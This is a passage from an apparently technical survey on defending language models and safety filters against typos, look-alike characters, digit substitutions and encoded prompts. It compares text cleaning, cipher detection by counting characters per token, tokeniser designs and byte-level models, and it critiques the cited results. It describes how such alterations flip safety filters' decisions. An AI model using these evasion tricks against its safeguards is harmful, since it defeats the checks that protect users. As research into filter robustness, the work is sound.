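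Mixed scripts are harder to handle, because a table that replaces every Cyrillic look-alike would damage ordinary Russian. The Russian word сор ("litter") would become the English word "cop". A safer rule replaces a look-alike only inside a word that mixes scripts. This repairs "dоctor" and leaves сор alone, but it misses an English word written entirely in Cyrillic letters. Freytag pointed out in a 2017 draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, that two strings in different scripts can match letter for letter. He added that a competent reader sees a wrong character and fills in the right one, but replacement tables don't work this way. A reader knows that the Greek letter in "an α particle" belongs there, whereas a table without the mixed-script rule would change the phrase to "an a particle".

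### Spaces and repeated letters

A program can repair "d o c t o r" by joining runs of single letters, but the same rule would turn the list "a b c" into "abc". A missing space is harder to repair than an extra one, since "nowhere" may be correct as written or may be "now here" with the space missing.

Cleaning can shorten a run of repeated letters to one letter or two. Keeping one turns "doctorrrr" into "doctor" but "goood" into "god". Keeping two gives "good" but also "doctorr", which a spelling corrector then has to fix. Neither rule should apply to numbers, because it would turn 1000000 into 10 or 100.

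Some writers use digits in place of letters, as in "d0ctor". Changing every digit back to a letter would damage "vitamin B12", so a cleaning program needs a rule for which digits to leave alone.

### Spelling correction

A corrector can score each candidate word w by how well it fits the sentence and how easily someone could have mistyped it:

score(w) = P(w | surrounding words) × P(typed text | w)

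For "doctro" there is one obvious candidate. "Docor" has two, because it is "doctor" without its t and also "decor" with one wrong letter. Suppose both slips are equally likely, so that only the first factor matters. If the corrector ignores the sentence and "doctor" is twenty times as common, it will always choose "doctor". In "We chose the docor for the living room", a corrector that takes the other words into account might give "decor" a probability of 0.01 and "doctor" 0.0002, and so choose correctly. (These numbers are invented.)

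Both kinds of corrector often get names wrong. Changing "Dr Smyth" to "Dr Smith" gives a more common name that fits the sentence equally well but refers to a different person. A wrong correction can also be worse than the typo, because a model may recover "doctor" from doct + ro, but a fluent sentence containing the wrong word gives it no sign of an error.

Much of the early work tried to make correctors reliable against typos chosen to do as much damage as possible. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, placed a word recogniser in front of a classifier. The recogniser represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered collection of the letters in between. It therefore represents "dcotor" and "doctor" identically, but not "doctro", because the last letter has changed. A neural network then uses the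 whole sentence to predict the intended word at each position. If it can't recognise a word, the system can leave the word as typed, replace it with a neutral word, or pass it to a second recogniser with broader training.

One well-chosen character edit per review reduced the accuracy of a BERT model that classified film reviews as positive or negative from 90.3% to 45.8%. The recogniser brought it back up to 75%. Pruthi and colleagues also found that a recogniser's effectiveness as a defence depends on more than its accuracy, because one that turns different typos of a word into many different outputs gives an attacker more to choose from.

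Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Encodings*, took that point further by grouping words that typos can confuse and giving each group a single code, instead of trying to find the right word. For example, "frm" could be "farm", "firm", "form" or "from" with a letter missing. If all four words and the typo share one code, the typo can't change what the model reads, but the model also can't distinguish "farm" from "firm". Groups also grow through chains of similar words, as "now" led to "hat" in the earlier argument against treating all close strings alike. Jones and colleagues therefore tried a second method, which keeps some confusable words apart to balance the stability of the codes against the information lost.

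Across six language tasks, BERT with these codes had an average accuracy of at least 71.3% against every combination of typos allowed in the tests. With a typo corrector from earlier work, accuracy was only 35.3% against a simple search for damaging typos, and a better search could have lowered it further. However, the codes reduced accuracy on clean text, which may not be worthwhile for a service whose users make only ordinary mistakes.

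### Code and web addresses

Code contains many things that a cleaning program would wrongly correct. Mady and colleagues' program collapses runs of white space, but Python uses the spaces at the start of a line to group instructions. A spelling corrector might break code by changing one occurrence of a misspelled variable name and not another. The Unicode forms are safe for most code, because they never change plain ASCII text.

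An unusual character in a web address may be the most important part of the message. An address with a Cyrillic а can lead to a different site from one that looks the same but uses a Latin a. If the program replaces the Cyrillic letter with the Latin one, a user who asks whether the link is safe will get an answer about the wrong site.

The usual remedy is to find web addresses, code blocks and numbers first and exclude them from the later steps. A web address that starts with "https" is easy to find, but a line of code in the middle of a sentence is harder.

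### Baszta: cleaning for a Polish filter

Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, tested text cleaning on a Polish safety filter with 124 million parameters. Their program replaces Cyrillic and Greek look-alikes, repairs spacing, collapses repeated letters and turns digits back into letters. It skips web addresses, email addresses and numbers.

The filter makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each of five categories, such as crime and hate. For each category, the F1 score combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of true cases that the filter flags. Macro F1 is the average over the five, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. The filter's macro F1 was 0.496 on 520 unaltered prompts.

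| Alteration | Macro F1, raw | Macro F1, cleaned | Flip rate, raw | Flip rate, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alikes | 0.477 | 0.496 | 0.055 | 0.000 |
| Digits for letters | 0.415 | 0.471 | 0.071 | 0.024 |
| Extra spaces | 0.409 | 0.485 | 0.100 | 0.024 |
| Repeated letters | 0.296 | 0.476 | 0.146 | 0.030 |
| Missing accents | 0.486 | 0.486 | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| Heavy combination | 0.343 | 0.426 | 0.124 | 0.078 |
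| Mean | 0.405 | 0.473 | 0.087 | 0.030 |

On average, cleaning recovered about three quarters of the lost score and prevented about two thirds of the flips. It helped most with repeated letters and extra spaces, which were not among the deliberate alterations in the filter's training data. That data did include look-alike characters and digits substituted for letters, and these alterations lowered the filter's score less even without cleaning.

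Missing accents make no difference to the comparison because the program doesn't try to restore them. In Polish, *sąd* means "court" and *sad* means "orchard", so the word *sad* on its own doesn't show whether an accent is missing.

The flip rate counts each category separately. Five decisions on each of 520 prompts make 2,600 decisions, so a rate of 0.030 means that about 80 still changed. If each change was in a different message, 15% of the messages would have a changed decision, so the rate could understate the remaining instability.

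Górski and colleagues call their test a "partly closed loop" because the program reverses changes that they made themselves. The test therefore shows that cleaning works against alterations its designers anticipated, but it probably overstates how much cleaning would help against others. They also estimate the uncertainty of macro F1 on this benchmark at about ±0.15, more than twice the average gain. Comparing the same prompts before and after cleaning removes some of that uncertainty, and the flip rates also suggest an improvement. A more serious problem for anyone planning to use the program is that all 520 prompts are harmful, so the benchmark can't measure how often cleaning would lead the filter to block a harmless message.

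### DeBERTa-ConPara: cleaning the training data too

Mady and colleagues tested whether it helps to clean a detector's training data as well as the text it classifies. They trained their detector on either raw or cleaned text, then ran each version on both. The table gives the share of machine-written texts that each version caught at a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones.

| | Run on raw text | Run on cleaned text |
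|---|---|---|
| Trained on raw text | 93.8% | 96.6% |
| Trained on cleaned text | 79.5% | 94.5% |

Cleaning the training data removed useful examples. Much of that data came from RAID, a benchmark that contains each text in its original form and in eleven altered versions. Three of the alterations only substitute look-alike characters, insert zero-width spaces or add extra white space. Cleaning turns these versions back into the original text, and routine deduplication then deletes them. In a sample of 1,892 texts, only 1,223 distinct ones remained, a loss of 35.4%.

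A detector trained on cleaned text, which contained none of these alterations, caught 11% of the texts with look-alike characters and 1% of those with zero-width spaces when run on raw text. Training on raw text raised these figures to 86% and 74%. Cleaning the input as well raised both to 97%, the same as for unaltered text. For the other kinds of alteration, such as paraphrases, cleaning made almost no difference.

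The low result in the bottom left of the table is convincing, but the ranking of the other three is less convincing. Each result comes from a single training run, and when Mady and colleagues trained one version three times with different random seeds, this measure varied by more than 10 points. The detectors trained on cleaned text also saw fewer examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of cleaning. A developer who will certainly clean all input may therefore lose little by cleaning the training data, but keeping it raw protects the system if the cleaning step fails or misses something.

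Cleaning the input changed average accuracy by at most 0.2 points on two English benchmarks without such alterations. But the program also strips accents, which can change a word's meaning in languages such as Italian, and Mady and colleagues didn't test it on languages other than English.

### What to send to the filter and the model

A filter and the model behind it should receive the same cleaned text, to avoid the cleaning mismatches described earlier. The simplest design runs one cleaning program once and passes its output to both. The developer still has to check how each tokeniser then changes the text, since one may apply NFKC and the other may not.

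The raw text is also worth keeping, because the model needs it to fix a line of code, copy a name exactly or explain a suspicious link. A moderator may want to see it when someone appeals, since it's the only evidence of what the user sent.

If the model gets the raw text in any form, the filter has to check the raw text too. A system can run the filter on the raw and cleaned versions and block the message if either is flagged. This can only reduce how many harmful messages get through, but it can increase false alarms. If the filter wrongly flags 3% of harmless messages in raw form and 4% in cleaned form, the combined rate will be between 4% and 7%, depending on how many messages it wrongly flags in both forms.

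### Counting characters per token

A system can also use the tokeniser to detect strange text without repairing it. Zychlinski and Kainan (2025), in *Broken-Token*, propose a simple statistic:

characters per token = number of characters ÷ number of tokens

A BPE vocabulary has long tokens for common strings, so ordinary English averages more characters per token than text in a cipher. In one example, GPT-4o's tokeniser splits 613 characters of English into 128 tokens, or 4.79 characters per token. After a cipher moves every letter three places along the alphabet, the same passage becomes 294 tokens, or 2.09 characters per token.

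Zychlinski and Kainan took 19,816 English prompts and encoded each in five ways, such as writing it backwards. The best threshold for each of the four tokenisers they tested lay between 2.69 and 2.92. Treating everything below the threshold as encoded was correct in 99.1% to 99.9% of cases.

Most of the errors seem to be false alarms. With Qwen 3's tokeniser, accuracy was 99.6% for four of the five encodings, even though these have little in common. The errors probably came from the ordinary English prompts, which were the same in every test. These prompts made up half of each test, so about 0.8% of them fell below the threshold. The same reasoning gives 0.4% for Llama 3.2 and 1.2% for Gemma 3. In a service where very few messages are encoded, most of the flagged ones could be harmless.

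The statistic is almost useless for detecting typos, because one altered word barely changes the average of a long message. Suppose the passage of 613 characters contains "doctor" as a single token and someone types "doctro", which GPT-4o's tokeniser splits in two. The passage now has 129 tokens, and its score falls from 4.79 to 4.75. It would take 82 such typos, bringing the total to 210 tokens, for the score to fall below the threshold of 2.92.

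Zychlinski and Kainan suggest using a sliding window to find short encoded passages inside ordinary text, and show one example with a window of five tokens. This wouldn't help with our typo, because "The doctro is here" has 18 characters and five tokens (counting doct + ro as two), or 3.6 characters per token. A smaller window also makes false alarms more likely. The ordinary sentence "I am on my way" has 14 characters and probably five tokens, so it scores 2.8, which is below GPT-4o's threshold.

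Languages that the tokeniser covers badly cause many more false alarms. Zychlinski and Kainan found that characters per token separated encoded English from Chinese and Arabic much less well. The problem would be worst where the tokeniser falls back to bytes. Pramod found that TinyLlama's tokeniser splits nearly all Odia text into bytes. Each Odia letter takes three bytes, so ordinary Odia would score about a third of a character per token, lower than any of the encoded English.

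They also run GPT-2's tokeniser, which often cuts a Chinese or Arabic character into tokens that are not valid characters on their own. Decoding each token separately produces at least one symbol per fragment, so the decoded text is longer than the original. For text in Latin letters, the two are usually the same length. A system can use this difference to recognise other scripts and exempt them from the threshold, but it then has no check for encoded text in those scripts. The method also doesn't help with languages that use Latin letters but are rare in the tokeniser's training data.

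Code is also likely to cause false alarms, although Zychlinski and Kainan report no test on it. The line "x = (a[i] + b[j])" has 17 characters, so it scores 1.7 if a tokeniser splits it into ten tokens. A service that programmers use would have to recognise code before applying the threshold, or check low-scoring messages more closely instead of blocking them.

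## Choosing a subword tokeniser

Cleaning rarely catches every typo, so a tokeniser still has to split words like "doctro". Someone training a model from scratch can choose the tokeniser's algorithm, vocabulary size, pre-splitting rules, training languages and treatment of characters missing from the vocabulary, and can also change how each token gets its embedding. Someone using a finished model has much less freedom because its embedding table fits only one vocabulary, but they can choose between models with different tokenisers.

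Many of these choices trade stability against length. If an edit changes one token of a six-token word, the other five stay the same, whereas an edit to a single-token word leaves no token unchanged. But six tokens take up six times as much of the model's context window as one, and the computation needed for attention grows faster than the length of the sequence.

### Fourteen models that differ only in their tokeniser

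Comparing finished models reveals little about tokenisers, because models such as Qwen and Llama also differ in design and training data. Altıntaş and colleagues therefore trained fourteen models of the same design, each with a different existing tokeniser. Each model has about a billion parameters, excluding embeddings, and was trained on about 100 billion tokens, 40 billion of them English and 15 billion each Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi. Models whose vocabularies share a token started with the same vector for it.

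The test has about 5,000 multiple-choice items. Most are altered versions of 40 easy questions, such as "The capital of France is", in all five languages. The rest come from sets of arithmetic and science questions. The table shows the average relative drop in accuracy for each group of alterations.

| Alteration | Example | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise (typos, look-alikes, scanning errors, lost spaces) | doctor → doctro | 15% | 21% |
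| Spelling and grammar mistakes | week → weak | 11% | 8% |
| Different word forms | Google is → Google's | 24% | 4% |
| Wrong keyboard or script | Turkish ş typed as s | – | 31% |
| Added accents and vowel marks | optional marks in Farsi | – | 44% |
| LaTeX formatting | 6 → $6$ | 22% | – |
| Scientific notation and diagrams | methane drawn with letters and lines | 28% | – |
| Styled Unicode letters | circled or full-width letters | 53% | – |

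The next table lists the tokenisers by vocabulary size. Bytes per token is the size of each model's training text in bytes divided by 100 billion tokens, so a higher number means shorter sequences for the same text.

| Tokeniser | Algorithm | Vocabulary | Bytes per token | Accuracy, clean English | Drop, English noise | Drop, other noise | Drop, all groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByT5 | bytes | 259 | 1.0 | 90% | 14% | 18% | 22% |
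| TokenMonster | its own | 32,000 | 2.2 | 88% | 10% | 18% | 17% |
| Phi-3 | BPE | 32,064 | 2.9 | 95% | 17% | 21% | 25% |
| GPT-2 | BPE | 50,257 | 2.6 | 95% | 14% | 21% | 25% |
| Comma | BPE | 64,000 | 2.8 | 95% | 11% | 20% | 22% |
| Multilingual BERT | WordPiece | 110,000 | 4.5 | 93% | 18% | 22% | 24% |
| Llama 3.2 | BPE | 128,256 | 4.5 | 100% | 15% | 24% | 26% |
| Tekken | BPE | 130,000 | 4.4 | 95% | 14% | 21% | 27% |
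| Qwen 3 | BPE | 151,646 | 4.1 | 95% | 16% | 23% | 26% |
| GPT-4o | BPE | 200,000 | 4.7 | 93% | 16% | 19% | 24% |
| BLOOM | BPE | 250,680 | 4.4 | 100% | 18% | 18% | 22% |
| Aya | BPE | 255,029 | 4.7 | 97% | 19% | 25% | 26% |
| XGLM | Unigram | 256,008 | 4.8 | 95% | 12% | 22% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 | BPE or Unigram | 256,128 | 4.7 | 97% | 16% | 25% | 26% |

TokenMonster lost the least, although its small vocabulary comes from English text alone. Its algorithm looks ahead and revises its splits, and its design limits how many token sequences can represent the same word. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that this consistency explains the result.

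The paper also reports TokenMonster's lower accuracy on clean text, which weakens the result considerably. TokenMonster scored 76% over all the unaltered questions, against an average of 84%. A 17% relative drop from 76% leaves about 63%. The same calculation gives between 62% and 67% for the other thirteen models, so TokenMonster answered about as many altered questions correctly as the rest. This estimate is rough because the two averages weight the questions differently. On English noise, TokenMonster would fall from 88% to about 79% and Llama 3.2 from 100% to 85%. A builder who wants the most correct answers to misspelled questions would prefer Llama's tokeniser, despite its larger relative drop.

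Small gaps in the table are also unreliable, because each of the 40 English questions is worth 2.5 points of clean accuracy. The model with Comma's tokeniser lost 5% with typos that hit a neighbouring key and 20% with other typos, while the model with Llama's lost 12% and 8%. Nothing obvious about the two tokenisers explains this reversal.

Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that the tokeniser affects robustness more than model size does. They trained models with Llama's tokeniser at 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and the average drops were 26%, 26% and 22%. But thirteen of the fourteen tokenisers had drops between 22% and 27%, so going from 1 to 7 billion parameters changed the drop almost as much as choosing among those thirteen. They also report that results were similar across sizes except on noise. For typos, a larger model may help as much as a different tokeniser, which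 would fit the earlier finding that larger Qwen models recover more from text split into characters.

### Whole words and vocabulary size

Altıntaş and colleagues observe that noise tends to do more harm when a tokeniser keeps words whole, because one wrong letter replaces a familiar token with unfamiliar pieces. If a tokeniser always split "doctor" into do + ct + or, the typo "doctro" would change only the last piece. The model would also have learned during training to combine those pieces into the word.

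Their figures for English fit this observation. The four tokenisers that split the smallest share of English words (multilingual BERT, Gemma 2, Aya and Phi-3, at 10–16%) lost 16–19% of their accuracy to English noise. The two subword tokenisers that split the most, TokenMonster at 56% and Comma at 34%, lost 10% and 11%. Across all thirteen subword tokenisers, the correlation between the share of split words and the drop in accuracy is about −0.77, or −0.67 without TokenMonster. Thirteen models is a small sample, and the relation seems specific to noise, since Altıntaş and colleagues found no significant correlation between such measures and results on the benchmark as a whole.

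A larger vocabulary has room for more whole words, so it should encode text in fewer tokens but less stably, though the effect on stability is small. With English noise, the four subword tokenisers with at most 64,000 entries lost 13% on average, and the nine larger ones lost 16%. The larger ones had higher clean accuracy, so both groups scored about 81% on the noisy questions.

Vocabulary size has a much clearer effect on length. The smaller vocabularies covered 2.2 to 2.9 bytes of the five-language text per token, and the larger ones covered 4.1 to 4.8. Most of this gap comes from languages other than English. GPT-2's tokeniser uses 1.30 tokens per English word, and Gemma's, with five times the vocabulary, uses 1.14. An English service could therefore use a smaller vocabulary with little increase in length, but these results give no clear reason to do so.

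A larger vocabulary doesn't necessarily contain more distinct words. Gemma 2 has separate tokens for "hello" and "Hello", each with and without a leading space, and the model has to learn that all four mean the same thing.

### Pre-splitting, missing characters and languages

Those four tokens show how pre-splitting can make a model sensitive to changes that readers ignore. TokenMonster has no fixed pre-splitting rules and represents many such variants with shared tokens. Capitalising the text raised the TokenMonster model's accuracy by 3%, while the average model lost 14%. The advantage is less clear for missing spaces. The TokenMonster model lost 13% and the average model 17%, but the model using Tekken, which pre-splits much as GPT-4o does, lost only 12%. TokenMonster also needs 1.75 tokens per English word, more than any other subword tokeniser in the test, though its small vocabulary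 may explain part of that.

Byte fallback matters when an edit adds a character that isn't in the vocabulary. Altıntaş and colleagues replaced words with emoji, for example "Japan" with the Japanese flag. Aya has a single token for that flag and lost 11% on the emoji questions. BLOOM, Llama 3.2 and TokenMonster spell the flag out in bytes and lost 20–25%. Multilingual BERT and XGLM turn it into an unknown marker and lost 29% and 33%. Using bytes doesn't guarantee a good result, though, since ByT5 lost 32%.

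For look-alike letters, the contents of the vocabulary may matter more than the fallback. Multilingual BERT has no fallback but lost 8%, less than the average of 11%, probably because it has tokens for ordinary Cyrillic letters. Fallback produces two to four tokens for each character missing from the vocabulary, so it doesn't lengthen text that the vocabulary covers.

The languages in a tokeniser's training text affect token counts much more than stability under noise. TokenMonster and GPT-2 learned their vocabularies from English only, and need 7.7 and 4.9 tokens per Farsi word, while XGLM needs 1.4. Yet noise in the other four languages lowered accuracy by 18% for the model using TokenMonster and 21% for the one using GPT-2's tokeniser, no more than the average of 21%. The GPT-2 tokeniser's model also came close to the average accuracy on clean text in all four languages. Both models were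 trained on a lot of text in those languages, which shows that a model can learn a language whose words its tokeniser splits badly. However, the service pays for the extra tokens in every message.

### The case for Unigram

One recommendation is to use Unigram tokenisers in filters, because *TokenBreak* (2025) found that a manipulation that misled other filters did not affect those with Unigram tokenisers. However, the paper compared only a handful of models.

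Other evidence doesn't show a general advantage. In the measurements by Tao and colleagues described earlier, random character noise disturbed a SentencePiece tokeniser the most, with a token-edit distance of 0.86 per clean token. That tokeniser may not use Unigram, however, because the SentencePiece software can also train BPE vocabularies. Altıntaş and colleagues note a similar ambiguity with Gemma 2, whose paper describes its tokeniser as Unigram while the version in a widely used software library is BPE.

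XGLM is therefore the only clear Unigram tokeniser in their test. It dropped only 12% on English noise, which is a good result, but did slightly worse than average on noise in other languages. Its good overall figure comes from normalisation. XGLM applies NFKC, so it dropped only 11% on styled letters, while every other tokeniser dropped at least 51%. Without the styled-letter tests, XGLM's average drop is 23%, and eight of the other thirteen tokenisers did better. Any developer can run NFKC before a BPE tokeniser and get much the same benefit.

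Rathore, Gole and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison in *SuTRA*, giving all their tokenisers a vocabulary of 32,000. They altered 10,000 words in each of three Indian languages and measured the Jaccard overlap between the tokens before and after. BPE scored 0.386 in Hindi, 0.305 in Marathi and 0.319 in Gujarati. Unigram scored 0.363, 0.294 and 0.320, so it was no steadier. The test measured only changes in the splits, not their effect on a filter's decisions.

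These results don't contradict *TokenBreak*. A tokeniser can handle one kind of edit well and still handle random edits poorly. A large change in the tokens also needn't change a filter's decision, because the model may recover the word from its pieces. The tokeniser usually comes with a model family. BERT uses WordPiece, RoBERTa uses BPE and XLM-RoBERTa uses Unigram, but these models were also trained on different data, so a filter built on one of them may be more stable for reasons unrelated to its tokeniser.

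To separate these causes, someone could train the same filter twice on the same data, once with a BPE vocabulary and once with a Unigram vocabulary of the same size, and compare the flip rates for several kinds of edit. Without such a test, a developer choosing between two filters should compare their measured flip rates rather than their tokenisation algorithms.

### Removing leftover tokens

BPE keeps short tokens in its vocabulary after merging them into longer ones, even when the short tokens are rarely used any more. For example, once "include" and "including" are tokens, "includ" almost never appears on its own. The model therefore learns little about such tokens in training, but a typo can make the tokeniser produce them.

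Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LiteToken*, remove these leftovers from finished tokenisers. They find them with two measures. One is the ratio

R = F₁ / (F₁ + F₂)

where F₁ is how often the token appears in the final split of a large text and F₂ is how often it appears inside longer tokens built from it. If "includ" stands alone 100 times and disappears into longer tokens 9,900 times, R is 0.01. (These counts are invented.) A low R isn't enough to justify removal, because useful pieces such as "re" also have one. The other measure is therefore the entropy of the neighbouring tokens, which is high when many different tokens can appear next to the piece. "Re" can precede many word endings, but "includ" has few possible successors. The method removes a token only if R is low and the entropy is low on at least one side.

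By this test, 4% to 10% of the mainly English entries in six widely used vocabularies are leftovers. The new tokeniser first splits text in the usual way. It then breaks any leftover token into the pieces that formed it and merges these again without using leftovers. For instance, democr + atically becomes democratic + ally. If doct counted as a leftover in the earlier toy vocabulary, "doctro" would change from doct + ro to do + ct + ro, and "doctor" would remain one token.

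Sun and colleagues tested this on 10,000 questions, each with one edit, without retraining the models. The scores below are F1, which measures how closely the words in a model's answer match those in the correct answer. Each clean score is the score on altered questions plus the published loss.

| Model and tokeniser | Clean | Altered | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, original | 81.44 | 79.66 | 1.78 |
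| Qwen3 8B, LiteToken | 80.98 | 80.16 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3 32B, original | 84.10 | 83.12 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 32B, LiteToken | 83.59 | 83.30 | 0.29 |

The loss shrinks by more than half, but partly because the clean score falls. For the 8B model, the clean score drops by 0.46 points while the score on altered questions rises by only 0.50. For the 32B model, the clean score drops by 0.51 and the altered score rises by only 0.18. If most messages are spelled correctly, the change could make a service slightly worse overall.

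The test also favours LiteToken, because Sun and colleagues designed every edit to produce a leftover token. Ordinary typos often don't produce one, so the average benefit should be smaller. LiteToken lengthened English sentences that contained a leftover token only slightly, from an average of 171.2 tokens to 173.8, or about 1.5%. It probably best suits someone who can't retrain a model and wants to avoid its least-trained tokens.

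### Protecting word roots

Rathore and colleagues' tokeniser, SuTRA, changes BPE's training so that it splits words into parts that carry meaning. The Hindi word *asādhāran* ("extraordinary") consists of *a-* ("not") and *sādhāran* ("ordinary"). In their example, standard BPE splits it into asā + dhāran, so neither part is a token, while SuTRA splits it into a + sādhāran.

SuTRA first groups each consonant with its dependent vowel signs, so that no later split can separate them. It then looks up where the meaningful parts of each word begin and end. When it considers merging two neighbouring pieces a and b, it doesn't use their frequency f alone, as BPE does, but the score

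S(a, b) = f × (1 − χ/f)^γ

where χ is the number of times the merge would cross one of those boundaries. The exponent γ starts at 4 and falls to 0 during training. At the start, a pair that occurs 1,200 times and crosses a boundary in a fifth of them scores 1,200 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 491. It loses to a pair that occurs 1,000 times and never crosses one. By the end, only frequency counts, which lets the tokeniser join common roots and endings into longer tokens.

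The table gives the Hindi results. Tokens per part is the number of tokens divided by the number of meaningful parts, and the last column measures how much an edit disturbs the tokens that cover the root.

| Tokeniser | Tokens per part | Overlap after edit | Disturbance of root |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordPiece | 1.21 | 0.413 | 0.249 |
| BPE | 1.29 | 0.386 | 0.228 |
| Unigram | 1.31 | 0.363 | 0.232 |
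| MorphTok | 2.60 | 0.801 | 0.067 |
| SuTRA | 1.41 | 0.875 | 0.042 |

MorphTok, an earlier tokeniser for Indian languages, also keeps most of its tokens, but it needs almost twice as many tokens as SuTRA. SuTRA produces 10% more tokens than BPE in Hindi, 29% more in Gujarati and 43% more in Marathi, although Rathore and colleagues conclude that it doesn't increase the number of tokens.

The overlap of 0.875 is surprisingly high. If an edit replaces one of a word's m tokens with a new one, the overlap is (m − 1)/(m + 1), which reaches 0.875 only when the word has 15 tokens. Even if the edit only adds a token, the word must have seven to reach that overlap. SuTRA seldom splits Hindi words into so many tokens, because its last step joins the pieces of the root in any word with more than three. The ranking may still be right, but someone should repeat the test before relying on the size of the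 advantage. SuTRA also can't protect a root from a typo inside it, because the typo changes the token's letters.

Rathore and colleagues report that SuTRA's splits match the meaningful parts of words best in Hindi and Marathi, with an F1 of 0.617 in Marathi against 0.507 for Unigram. But the F1 calculated from their precision and recall figures is 0.508 for SuTRA and 0.617 for Unigram, so the two scores were probably swapped.

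In translation between Hindi and Marathi, SuTRA scored on average 3.8 points higher than BPE on chrF2, a measure based on matching strings of characters. The headline gain of 8.08 points matches SuTRA's lead over the average of all six other tokenisers, one of which did very badly. The test used text without added typos, so nobody has yet shown that SuTRA's steadier splits make a model's output steadier.

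### Building a token's vector from its bytes

A builder can also leave the split alone and change the embeddings, which ordinarily start out unrelated to spelling. Shravan (2026), in *Kronecker Embeddings*, computes each token's vector from its spelling:

v(token) = W × (scaled sum over i of b(cᵢ) ⊗ p(i))

Here b(cᵢ) is a list of 256 numbers, all 0 except for a 1 at the value of the token's i-th byte, and p(i) is a similar list with its 1 at position i. The Kronecker product ⊗ combines them into a grid with a single 1, which shows which byte is at position i. The sum of the grids for all the bytes describes the whole token, and the learned matrix W converts this sum into a vector of the size the model needs.

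Before W is applied, the similarity of two tokens depends on how many bytes they share in the same positions. The tokens "doct" and "doctor" share four, so their cosine similarity is 4/√(4 × 6) ≈ 0.82. This gives the model strong evidence that the first piece of "doctro" is related to "doctor". The second piece provides no such evidence, because "ro" and "or" have no letter in the same position and their similarity is 0.

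Shravan acknowledges a weakness in the method: unrelated words with similar spellings also get similar vectors. "Compute" and "commute" share six of seven letters in the same positions and score 0.86, higher than "doct" and "doctor". Later layers have to distinguish them. If a token's leading space counts as its first byte, it shifts every letter by one position, so "run" with and without the space would have nothing in common at this stage.

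Shravan compared the method with an ordinary embedding table in a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, trained on 2.5 billion tokens. Across 110 pairs of clean and misspelled prompts, the model's top prediction for the next token stayed the same in 61 pairs (55.5%) with the new embeddings and 52 (47.3%) with the ordinary ones, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The average KL divergence, which measures the difference between the full probability distributions, was also lower with the new embeddings, at 0.79 compared with 0.86.

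The two models also differed in their output layers. The ordinary model used one table for both reading and predicting tokens. The new method can't share a table, so its model had a separate output layer, which may explain part of the improvement. Shravan has also released models with up to 120 billion parameters that use these embeddings, but they include other new components, so they can't isolate the effect of the embeddings.

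Kronecker embeddings keep the same tokeniser, so text takes no more tokens than before. Computing the vectors as needed added at most 0.24% to training step time in two larger models. Trying the method therefore adds little training time for someone already planning to train a model, but the evidence that it helps with typos is still limited.

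## Reading bytes, characters or images instead of subwords

Kronecker embeddings build a token's vector from its bytes, but a subword tokeniser still decides where each token begins and ends. Some models read single characters, single bytes or an image of the text instead of subwords, so a typo can't break a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces.

### How far an edit spreads

If every character is its own token, inserting, deleting or replacing a character changes one token, and swapping two neighbours changes two. After k such edits, the token-edit distance is at most 2k, however long the words are. UTF-8 uses up to four bytes per character, so the limit for a byte-level model is 8k, or 2k if the text uses only unaccented Latin letters. Subword tokenisers have no comparably low limit, because one wrong letter can turn a single-token word into as many tokens as it has letters.

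| Unit | doctor | doctro | dоctor, with a Cyrillic о in second place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character | d o c t o r | last two units change | one unit changes |
| Byte (hexadecimal) | 64 6F 63 74 6F 72 | last two units change | 6F becomes D0 BE |
| Image | six letter shapes | last two shapes change | no change, if the font draws both letters alike |

Reading characters or bytes instead of subwords doesn't solve the look-alike problem. Cyrillic "о" is encoded as the bytes D0 BE, which have nothing in common with 6F, the byte for Latin "o". Cyrillic letters rarely appear inside English words in ordinary text, so the model has little chance to learn that one can stand in for the other. Using a table to replace look-alikes before the text reaches the model is still more reliable.

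A small change in the input can also do a lot of harm, since the model has to recognise the word from the letters that remain. In Altıntaş and colleagues' comparison of fourteen tokenisers, the byte-level model lost about as much accuracy on noisy English questions as the average model. However, it was at a disadvantage because every model trained on the same number of tokens, which meant it trained on only between a fifth and a half as much text as the others.

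### CANINE and ByT5

Google researchers released two early models of this kind in 2021. ByT5, the simpler of the two, adapts T5, an existing model with an encoder that processes input and a decoder that generates output, to take UTF-8 bytes as input. Every byte passes through every layer of the encoder, so long texts require a lot of computation.

CANINE is an encoder-only model, so it produces vectors for classification or search rather than text. It reads Unicode code points, one per character, so a Hindi letter counts as one unit instead of three bytes. Its first layer mixes information between nearby characters. The next step merges each group of four positions into one, and a deep stack of ordinary layers then processes the shorter sequence.

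Tao and colleagues compared CANINE, the character-level encoder mentioned earlier, with three subword encoders (BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT) at judging sentence similarity. All four had the same final training, which used 50,000 sentence pairs to teach them to give similar vectors to sentences with related meanings. With 10% of characters replaced at random, CANINE kept 70% of its clean quality, while the subword encoders kept 49–55%. With 10% of words dropped, all four kept 85–90%, so CANINE's advantage was specific to spelling.

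This is the best evidence for character-level reading, but other explanations are possible. The four models shared only the last stage of training. Before that, they had learned from different texts in different ways, and such differences can affect robustness more than the tokeniser does. Among the nine finished embedding models that Tao and colleagues tested, GTR-T5 lost quality most slowly under character noise, although its tokeniser's output changed the most. Its fitted curve still implies that it keeps only about 57% of its quality at this noise rate, well below CANINE.

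The noise in this test also suited CANINE. Replacing a character leaves the length of the text unchanged, so the same positions still fall into the same groups of four. Insertions and deletions move them. Take "the doctor is in", with _ for a space:

| Text | Groups of four |
|---|---|
| Original | the_ + doct + or_i + s_in |
| "doctor" → "doctro" | the_ + doct + ro_i + s_in |
| "the" → "te" | te_d + octo + r_is + _in |

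The swap changes one group, while the lost letter changes all four. CANINE's first layer probably reduces this effect, because each position already carries some information about its neighbours before the merge. A fair test would repeat the comparison with deleted characters.

### Letting the text decide the groups

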